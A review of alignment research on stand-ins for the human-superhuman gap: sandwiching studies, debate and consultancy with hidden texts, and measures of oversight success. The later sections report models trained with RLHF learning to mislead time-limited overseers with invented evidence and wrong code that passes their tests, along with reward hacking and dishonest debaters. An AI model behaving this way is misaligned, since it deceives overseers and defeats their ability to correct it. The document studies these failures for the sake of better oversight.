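# Stand-ins for the human-superhuman capability gap in alignment experiments

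## Why oversight experiments need a stand-in

Developers of large language models such as the ones that power ChatGPT rely on people to assess whether a model behaves well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) thought that models had already passed the point where typical people can consistently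 evaluate their output without help.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. An earlier definition, from 2016, concerned how to train a model well when human attention is limited, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on ability, and asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Choosing better raters or giving them better tools would help somewhat, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such measures will probably fall short on hard-to-supervise tasks, because human judgement itself has limits. Researchers have proposed several more elaborate protocols, but *Comprehension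 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented use of one in production by a leading AI company, so the case for them rests on theory and experiment.

### Counting an overseer's mistakes

If a programmer checks a long program written by a model and approves it despite a fault, an experimenter can record the approval as a mistake only if somebody knows about the fault. If the programmer approves ninety programs out of a hundred, they may have reviewed carefully and found ninety sound programs, or the model may have fooled them many times. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs a reference answer, which is the correct answer, known to the experimenter and withheld from the overseer, here the programmer.

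When a model surpasses everyone at a task, there may be nobody who can reliably judge its work. Some tasks avoid this problem because they can be checked mechanically. The rules of Go determine who won a game however baffling the moves were, and a good set of tests can determine whether a program returns the right outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose programming contests and grid puzzles for this reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. But they ultimately care about research ideas, experimental designs and long-range plans, which no program can check.

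Researchers therefore create an artificial gap between overseer and model to stand in for the gap between humans and a superhuman model. They choose a task whose answer someone or something can determine, and set up the experiment so that the overseer cannot easily do so.

### The common recipe

The experiments have four parts in common. An overseer with some handicap must judge, correct or train a more capable model. Researchers call the overseer a judge when its task is to give a verdict. The more capable model, with more skill or information than the overseer, stands in for the superhuman system. The experimenters hold the reference answers, and a rule sets what the overseer may use.

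Bowman and colleagues build on a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which non-experts may question or train the model as they like but may not use any help from experts, including written materials. Experts only grade the outcome at the end. The restriction matters because a textbook would make the non-experts less limited overseers, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the textbook. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could not read the story under dispute and saw only the passages that others quoted from it, but an endless exchange could have revealed the entire story. The researchers therefore limited the length of quotations and deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round.

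The faulty program shows how differently researchers can build the gap:

- People who cannot write code decide, with the strong model's help, whether the program works, and an experienced engineer marks their verdict afterwards.
- A judge who can code never sees the program, only the lines that the models choose to quote: an information gap.
- A small language model sees the whole program but reads code less well than the larger model whose claims it must judge: an ability gap.
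- A small model labels thousands of programs as sound or faulty, with errors, and the experimenters train a large model on those labels to see whether it becomes more accurate than the model that labelled them.
- An engineer breaks a working program on purpose, notes where, and leaves the overseer to find the planted flaw.

McAleese and colleagues did the last of these with real material, paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

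### Debate and consultancy

The recipe doesn't specify how the overseer gets help. Many of the experiments test debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

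An example from Irving and colleagues shows how debate might help a weak judge. One debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below some large limit, a count that the judge could never carry out. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again points to the false part, and so on until a single number remains, which the judge can test. For a limit of one million, this takes about twenty halvings. Irving and colleagues also prove a general theorem: when both debaters play perfectly, a judge restricted to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. If the same judge instead checks proposed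 answers directly, it can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and real arguments may not split so neatly. A debater who can point to one broken line in the faulty program gives the judge something small to check. But McAleese and colleagues observe that complex real bugs may spread over many lines and be hard to explain simply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews earlier work that found a related weakness, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long, tangled argument that the honest debater has no short way to answer.

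To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single consultant argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, so training rewards a model for sounding truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to ordinary use of a chatbot, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

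An ordinary chatbot, however, does not argue for the wrong answer on half the questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat for this reason. They also test open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would choose, and Elasky and colleagues use that version as their main comparison. Kenton and colleagues think debate has much better evidence in its favor when it clearly beats the judge answering alone than when it beats consultancy. The difference between these baselines matters for interpreting nearly every debate result.

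### Measuring how much of the gap closes

Accuracy alone does not show how far a method has brought a weak overseer towards what the strong model could do. Burns and colleagues therefore defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

In their experiments, the weak score is that of a small model trained on correct labels. The result is the score of a large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. Then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the method has closed half the distance. A value of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if its labels had been correct. Later work,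 such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), keeps the formula.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio, so it hides the size of the gap. If the baseline, the method and the ceiling score 60%, 70% and 80%, PGR is 0.5. Scores of 78%, 79% and 80% also give 0.5, though the method has gained only one point. PGR also depends on the ceiling, which is an estimate of what the strong model can do. If the ceiling in the first example were 100%, the same result of 70% would give only 0.25. All three scores require reference answers, so researchers can't calculate PGR for a task whose answers no one can mark.

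### Seven features of the real gap

How much we can learn about superhuman models from an experiment depends on which features of the real gap its stand-in reproduces. The following list is our own, compiled from the limits that researchers name when they discuss their designs.

1. **The overseer can neither do the task nor check it unaided.** Irving and colleagues separate these two inabilities. A person may be unable to steer a robot through a backflip and still recognise a good one, and ordinary human feedback then suffices. Oversight becomes hard when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to notice.

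2. **The gap spans many abilities, persuasion among them.** Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and they criticise experiments in which the judge merely lacks a text. They are also unsure whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments.

3. **The overseer's errors are systematic, and the strong model can predict them.** Random slips partly cancel out over many labels. If a rater always trusts a confident tone, the labels teach confidence. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a post on the research group's blog, points out that a strong model may fit its training data better by learning the supervisors' inaccuracies along with the task. Burns and colleagues suspect that future models will do this to humans more readily than present models do it to smaller ones.

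4. **The model's knowledge is not already in human text.** Today's models have read people's answers to many of the test questions, or to questions much like them, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their knowledge artificially easy to draw out. Bowman and colleagues make a similar point about their multiple-choice questions, a format that is common on the web.

5. **The model trains against the overseer's verdicts, or has aims of its own.** A model that earns reward from a judge has reason to find the judge's weak spots; when it learns to win approval without doing the task better, researchers speak of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues only prompt finished models to play debaters, and Elasky and colleagues likewise measure verdicts without training on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does train models on a judge model's verdicts, and reports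 runs in which those verdicts tracked the truth less well as training went on. Aims are harder to produce on demand. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* imitates them by making models defend the right answer exactly half of the time, which yields dishonest arguments but no hidden purpose behind them.

6. **Nobody has a reference answer with which to tune the method.** Experimenters do have one, and they use it. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times while improving them, though they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, and acknowledge that this removed a central difficulty: people overseeing a superhuman model must decide for themselves when a method has become reliable enough to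 use.

7. **The gap may be very large.** Kenton and colleagues note that their strong models remained far from superhuman in many respects. Success across a small gap need not carry over to a wide one. Elasky and colleagues cite an analysis of four games in which every oversight protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A stand-in that lacks some of these features can still be informative if we know which way the omission biases the result. Burns and colleagues think their results look too good, both because their setup lacks the imitation of errors and because the training text contains human answers. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune current models to answer questions directly and hardly at all to judge debates, so debate may look weaker in their experiments than it would with practised judges.

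The absence of a reference answer is a special case, because an experiment that fully reproduced it could not be scored. Researchers can approximate it by withholding the answers from everyone who develops or applies the method until the final test. In Cotra's proposal, the experts withhold the answers.

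## Non-experts overseeing expert-level tasks

Cotra's proposal concerns what she called narrowly superhuman models, which know more than most people about one subject but may be far from superhuman overall. Bowman and colleagues explain the idea with one of her examples, medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor could read, along with outdated studies, debunked claims and social media users' opinions. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only the sound advice out of it, without consulting a doctor or medical textbook. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Once they are satisfied, doctors examine the result.

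This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but they lack some of the experts' knowledge or skill. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They hope to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, since no expert could correct them if the model surpassed every expert.

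### Choosing a task

Only some tasks suit this design:

- Experts or an answer key must be able to score the outcome reliably.
- The model must be better at the task than the non-experts are, or they would have little reason to consult it.
- Simple methods must leave room for improvement, and the model should fall short mainly because people fail to draw out what it knows. If a larger model would solve the problem without any better oversight, a higher score says little about the oversight.
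- The researchers need some method that has a realistic chance of doing better.

The third condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewed more than forty datasets for tasks where people and models both make mistakes. They required reference answers that were at least 90% accurate and a test model that scored below 70%, which left eight datasets. A common problem with the rejected datasets was that the model already scored close to the maximum.

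Scoring is also difficult when the task is larger than a single question. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software development. A user wants a program but can neither specify it fully nor verify the result, and an expert who takes no part in making it evaluates it at the end. Reviewing a whole codebase takes a lot of work, even for the expert. The expert may also mark the model down for a coding fault when the evaluation is meant to test whether the model understood what the user wanted.

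### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment on the sandwiching plan and simplified the plan in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, and each had four options. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, so many of its questions require specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

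The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that the researchers had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and a reset button cleared the conversation so that an early mistake would not shape the model's later answers.

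Bowman and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, weighted majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
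| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best prompting method made the model write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the version that a second model rated highest. Participants who used the model beat this method by about ten points on both tasks, but they closed only about 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY. The expert scores are rough, since the one for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve and the one for QuALITY comes from groups of readers with no time limit.

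Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and specific facts before mentioning the question. One explained that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". On MMLU, they presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it.

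Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy justified. With the model, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded confident and they could not check it. Bowman and colleagues list this overconfidence among their reasons not to rely on the method when the stakes are high. They also note that conversation reveals only what the model will state when asked, and that retraining or inspecting the model might reveal more.

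Another caveat is that the researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group, so the reported averages cover only four people per task. Working alone, the excluded participants scored far higher than the others, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, and beat the model's best result. The researchers left them out because people who do not need the model cannot stand in for non-experts, but they acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless.

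### Who knew the answer?

A person working with a model can outperform either one alone even if the person does no overseeing in the usual sense. If each knows answers that the other doesn't, the person can answer the familiar questions and accept whatever the model proposes for the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This does not prove that cross-examination failed, because participants may have had longer conversations about harder questions. But if participants mostly pooled their knowledge with the model's, their advantage over the model alone will shrink as models come to know everything the participants know. Recchia and colleagues note that this doesn't explain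 the gains on QuALITY, where participants could consult the story.

To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the researchers designed a new study with questions that laypeople probably could not answer. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 online participants answered four two-option questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, and they told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, and always accepting the model's direct answer would give 75%.

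Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, those who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several replies. These are successes of oversight, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

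In a second study, they gave people web access and much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and paid them at least $840 for the full set. Everyone saw an answer and explanation by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would have been useful for a layperson to research, so this was a weak test of guided research.

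After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. An explanation of a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a participant who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

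### The errors people still catch

Average accuracy can hide overseers' failure to catch a model's mistakes. If a model is right three times out of four and persuades people to agree with it, their average score will rise, but they will lose the ability to correct it. Overseers add something only where the model is wrong, so their accuracy on those cases is especially important.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with a real-world task, checking facts in answers from its Gemini models. Online raters with no particular skill in fact-checking judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. They had passed a general competence check and could search the web. A fact-checking model that also searched the web agreed with reference labels from high-quality raters 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters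 and 80.6% for their majority vote.

The researchers ran the fact-checking model 50 times on every sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for all others gave an accuracy of 89.3%, slightly better than the model alone.

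They then showed raters different parts of the model's work on the difficult sentences. Only the search results with selected quotations, shown without the model's reasoning or verdict, raised average accuracy significantly. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly and did not lower it on those the model had misjudged. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached as much as 86% where the model was right but fell below that of unaided raters where it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

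In a later round, with a more practised pool of raters, unaided accuracy over all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output, which included the model's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Researchers who test newcomers only once may therefore recommend a form of help that would make experienced overseers less accurate.

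Shi and colleagues found a similar loss of useful corrections on a broader set of tasks, from reasoning problems and factual questions to spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. A majority vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. With so small a gap, this barely counts as a sandwiching experiment, but the raters and the model made different mistakes. Always picking the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

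In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second form, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. On the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the first method and 11.5 with the second. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so the overall scores, 61.7% and 64.5%, hardly changed. Raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second.

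Shi and colleagues present these as observational comparisons, which cannot show that the assistance caused the change. On two of the datasets, the assistants also lacked web search, which the benchmark models had. Still, the pattern agrees with the results of Jain and colleagues, and it appeared with two models and two methods.

### Short deadlines and models that learn to convince

None of these experiments trained the model to win the overseer's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a model before and after such training. Their overseers had relevant skills. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, for questions on QuALITY texts, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python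 for programming problems.

Time limits created the gap. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, given the text and the model's argument for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The reference answers came from readers who had taken as long as they needed and from programmers who, also without a time limit, had written an average of 34 tests per problem.

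Human verdicts were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, which predict human ratings. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they found that their overseers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with an overseer's verdict almost as closely as two overseers agreed with each other.

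Training made people approve the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs became hardly more correct. The overseers got worse at judging outputs in all three setups. In the table, the error rate covers all of their verdicts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

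| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They had not become careless, as they used their full three minutes in both cases. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

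Training changed the models in ways that defeated the overseers' usual checks. Before training, a QuALITY model might defend one answer and end up supporting the other, which alerted overseers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs now often passed every test an overseer wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure, so overseers relied on tests even more.

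Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the likely cause of the misleading behavior is the flawed reward rather than the training method. The models that learned to mislead people had only 7 billion parameters and were trained on ordinary rewards, not ones designed to encourage deception. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had found deliberately inserted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did little better than chance on these models' errors.

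The study covers only two kinds of task, and overseers could judge an output only as right or wrong. Wen and colleagues did not compare overseers of different skill. They also set a single deadline for each task, so the results don't show how much more time the overseers would have needed to recover.

### Missing expertise, missing time and missing tools

The studies handicap their overseers in different ways, and missing expertise comes closest to the real gap between humans and superhuman AI. A layperson can follow every sentence of an explanation of contract law and still be unable to tell whether the rule it cites applies. But people who reliably lack the right knowledge are hard to find. Bowman's participants scored 57% on MMLU unaided, against 25% for guessing, so they already knew a good deal. Recchia and colleagues' participants were closer to true non-experts, scoring just above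 chance unaided.

A deadline is easier to control. Researchers can choose its length, then lift it and have the same people produce reference answers. It also matches how companies collect feedback, since paid raters often spend only minutes on an answer. But the overseer is still able to understand all of the material. A hurried reader can check any single claim, as Bowman's participants did when they searched the story for the model's quotations. A company could make up for the lack of time by paying for more hours or dividing the work among more people, but neither would help if nobody understood the answer.

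Some of what looks like ignorance in non-experts is a lack of tools. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues also recruited a separate group of ten people who used web search but saw no model output. They scored 73%, about the same as participants who had both search and model output. In the first study, people with neither had scored 55%. The two studies differed in questions, pay and time, and ten people is a very small sample, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to search. But if search closes most of the gap, the experiment has mainly measured the effect of not having it.

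Rein and colleagues set out to avoid this problem with GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions designed to separate experts from skilled non-experts with web access. On a task like this, overseers with ordinary tools still lack the relevant expertise. However, models now score above the experts on GPQA, so those experts can no longer serve as the more capable group that a sandwiching experiment requires.

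Tools can also become a weakness when the model trains against them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programmers could run any program they liked, and the models learned to write incorrect programs that passed the kind of test people write in ten minutes.

### How close these overseers are to the real ones

Studies with human overseers capture real human error, which a simulated judge may not reproduce. People became more confident after research that should have made them doubt, and chose the model's leading answer over a correct alternative. These errors are systematic, so asking more people will not necessarily remove them. The overseers' ignorance is also real, at least where researchers choose questions as carefully as Recchia and colleagues did.

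When non-experts oversee expert-level tasks, some human can always understand the answer. A lawyer can explain why a contract is void, and a layperson with enough patience could follow. There is always a true explanation in human terms that the non-expert could find or an honest model could give. A superhuman model might base a correct answer on considerations that can't be explained in human terms. Oversight methods that depend on explanation are therefore easier to apply in these experiments than they might be later.

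The gap is also narrow. Bowman's best model was about eight points ahead of unaided participants on MMLU and 18 points ahead on QuALITY, and it made enough clumsy mistakes that an attentive person could notice some. Overseers of a model that is rarely wrong would get little practice in catching errors and would have good reason to stop looking. Recchia and colleagues observed the confirmation bias with a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, and the bias could well be stronger with a better model.

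Paid participants' average scores may underestimate what a professional team could do. Most participants had little training and no stake beyond their fee, whereas a company overseeing a dangerous system could select and train people for the job. Jain and colleagues' raters improved by more than seven points with practice. Of the ten people Recchia and colleagues tested without the model, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen its answers. But researchers can't simply recruit the best people for a sandwiching experiment, because they may no longer need the model, and Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants for performing too well.

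## Debates in which the judge cannot see the text

Hiding a text from the judge solves this recruitment problem. Even a skilled reader knows nothing about an obscure story they haven't read, and researchers can reuse the same person as a non-expert by choosing another story. The debaters have read the story, so they are the experts. Much of the early evidence on debate with language models comes from experiments with this information gap.

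### How the design works

The stories and questions come from QuALITY. Michael and colleagues used only its science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright texts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did the same. Judges can rarely work out what happens in such a story from general knowledge. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

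A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a hard question, which readers with unlimited time answer correctly and most readers with 45 seconds get wrong.
2. They keep two of its four answers: the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most plausible.
3. They give the story to two debaters and assign each of them an answer to defend.
4. The debaters argue in writing and may quote the story. Software shows the judge which quotations are genuine.
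5. The judge, who has seen only the question, the two answers and the debate, picks an answer or gives a probability for each.

In the version by Khan and colleagues, the software searches the story for the exact words of the quotation, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds them and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.

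An invented example shows how one quotation can decide a debate. In a story about a space freighter, Captain Marr turns her ship around halfway to Saturn, and a judge who has not read the story must decide why. Debater A defends the correct answer, that she is going back for a mechanic she left behind. Debater B must argue that the ship is short of fuel, and quotes the line "The needle lay flat against its pin." The software verifies that the line is in the story, and the judge leans towards B. Debater A then quotes Marr telling her crew, "That needle hasn't moved since the refit. The tanks are nearly full." This quotation is also genuine, and it explains away B's evidence. Debater B replies that Marr was lying to keep the crew calm, and offers the line "She had never lied to them about fuel before." The story contains no such sentence, so the software labels it unverified, and the judge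 chooses A.

Khan and colleagues limited debates to three rounds and 900 words in total. Michael and colleagues allowed each round to reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Their judges decided when to stop, and the researchers scored them with this formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50% at once scores −1. One who continues twice scores about −0.25 if they then give 90% to the correct answer, or about −3.4 if they give 90% to the wrong one. The formula therefore rewards judges for stating their actual confidence and for stopping when another round would teach them little.

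### Early debates that did not help

The first experiments on QuALITY gave judges some access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers and select supporting passages. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to search the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with both the passages and the arguments added. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

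The two writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other's claims. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw the story and the selected passages were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance, but the results gave no evidence that debate helped.

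In the one-round study, nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they distrusted and ignored the arguments. They could do this because they had access to the story. Michael and colleagues suspected this access had weakened the test. They also thought the debates were too short to make debaters defend a lie, and that judges needed to be able to ask questions.

### Skilled human debaters

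Michael and colleagues changed all three features by hiding the story completely, letting the judge ask questions and letting debates run until the judge ended them. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant, always with a human judge.

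| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as the expert | 80% | 78% |

When the experts were human, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds (an average of 2.7, compared with 4.0). Human debaters had revealed only 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge could have reached only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

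The advantage of debate depended on how well the experts could lie. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so poor at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%). It also quoted less than half as much new material as the human experts and kept repeating quotations.

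Michael and colleagues concluded that debate improves with more skilled experts while consultancy gets worse. But they compared only two levels of skill, and neither of GPT-4's results differed significantly from the human ones. The evidence for debate itself is also modest. Its 10-point advantage over consultancy with human experts barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two conditions differed somewhat in who took part and how much practice they had. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

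### Model debaters

In a 2023 research update, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an attempt at Anthropic to train models to debate. In earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so he reduced the debate to a single round in which neither debater saw the other's argument. A version of Claude 2 wrote arguments for both answers, and another version judged them. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers.

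Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But a judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored 67%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It may have picked up clues from the wording or remembered some of the texts. Michael and colleagues warn that the Gutenberg stories were probably in models' training data. A hidden story is therefore a less reliable handicap for a model than for a person. Radhakrishnan also hoped that more skilled debaters would make judges more accurate, but he found no strong effect.

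Khan and colleagues did find one. They made models more persuasive without retraining them. In their main method, called best-of-N, a debater writes up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model, which has not read the story, keeps the one most likely to convince the judge. This selection does not use the correct answers. The researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection, and rated their persuasiveness with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions.

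The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive debaters argued better for both answers, but the improvement was larger for the correct one. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate result has some support from human judges, who did worse when weaker models replaced GPT-4-Turbo as debaters.

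For the main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions of each argument. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed most with the others' and who gave the best explanations.

| | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

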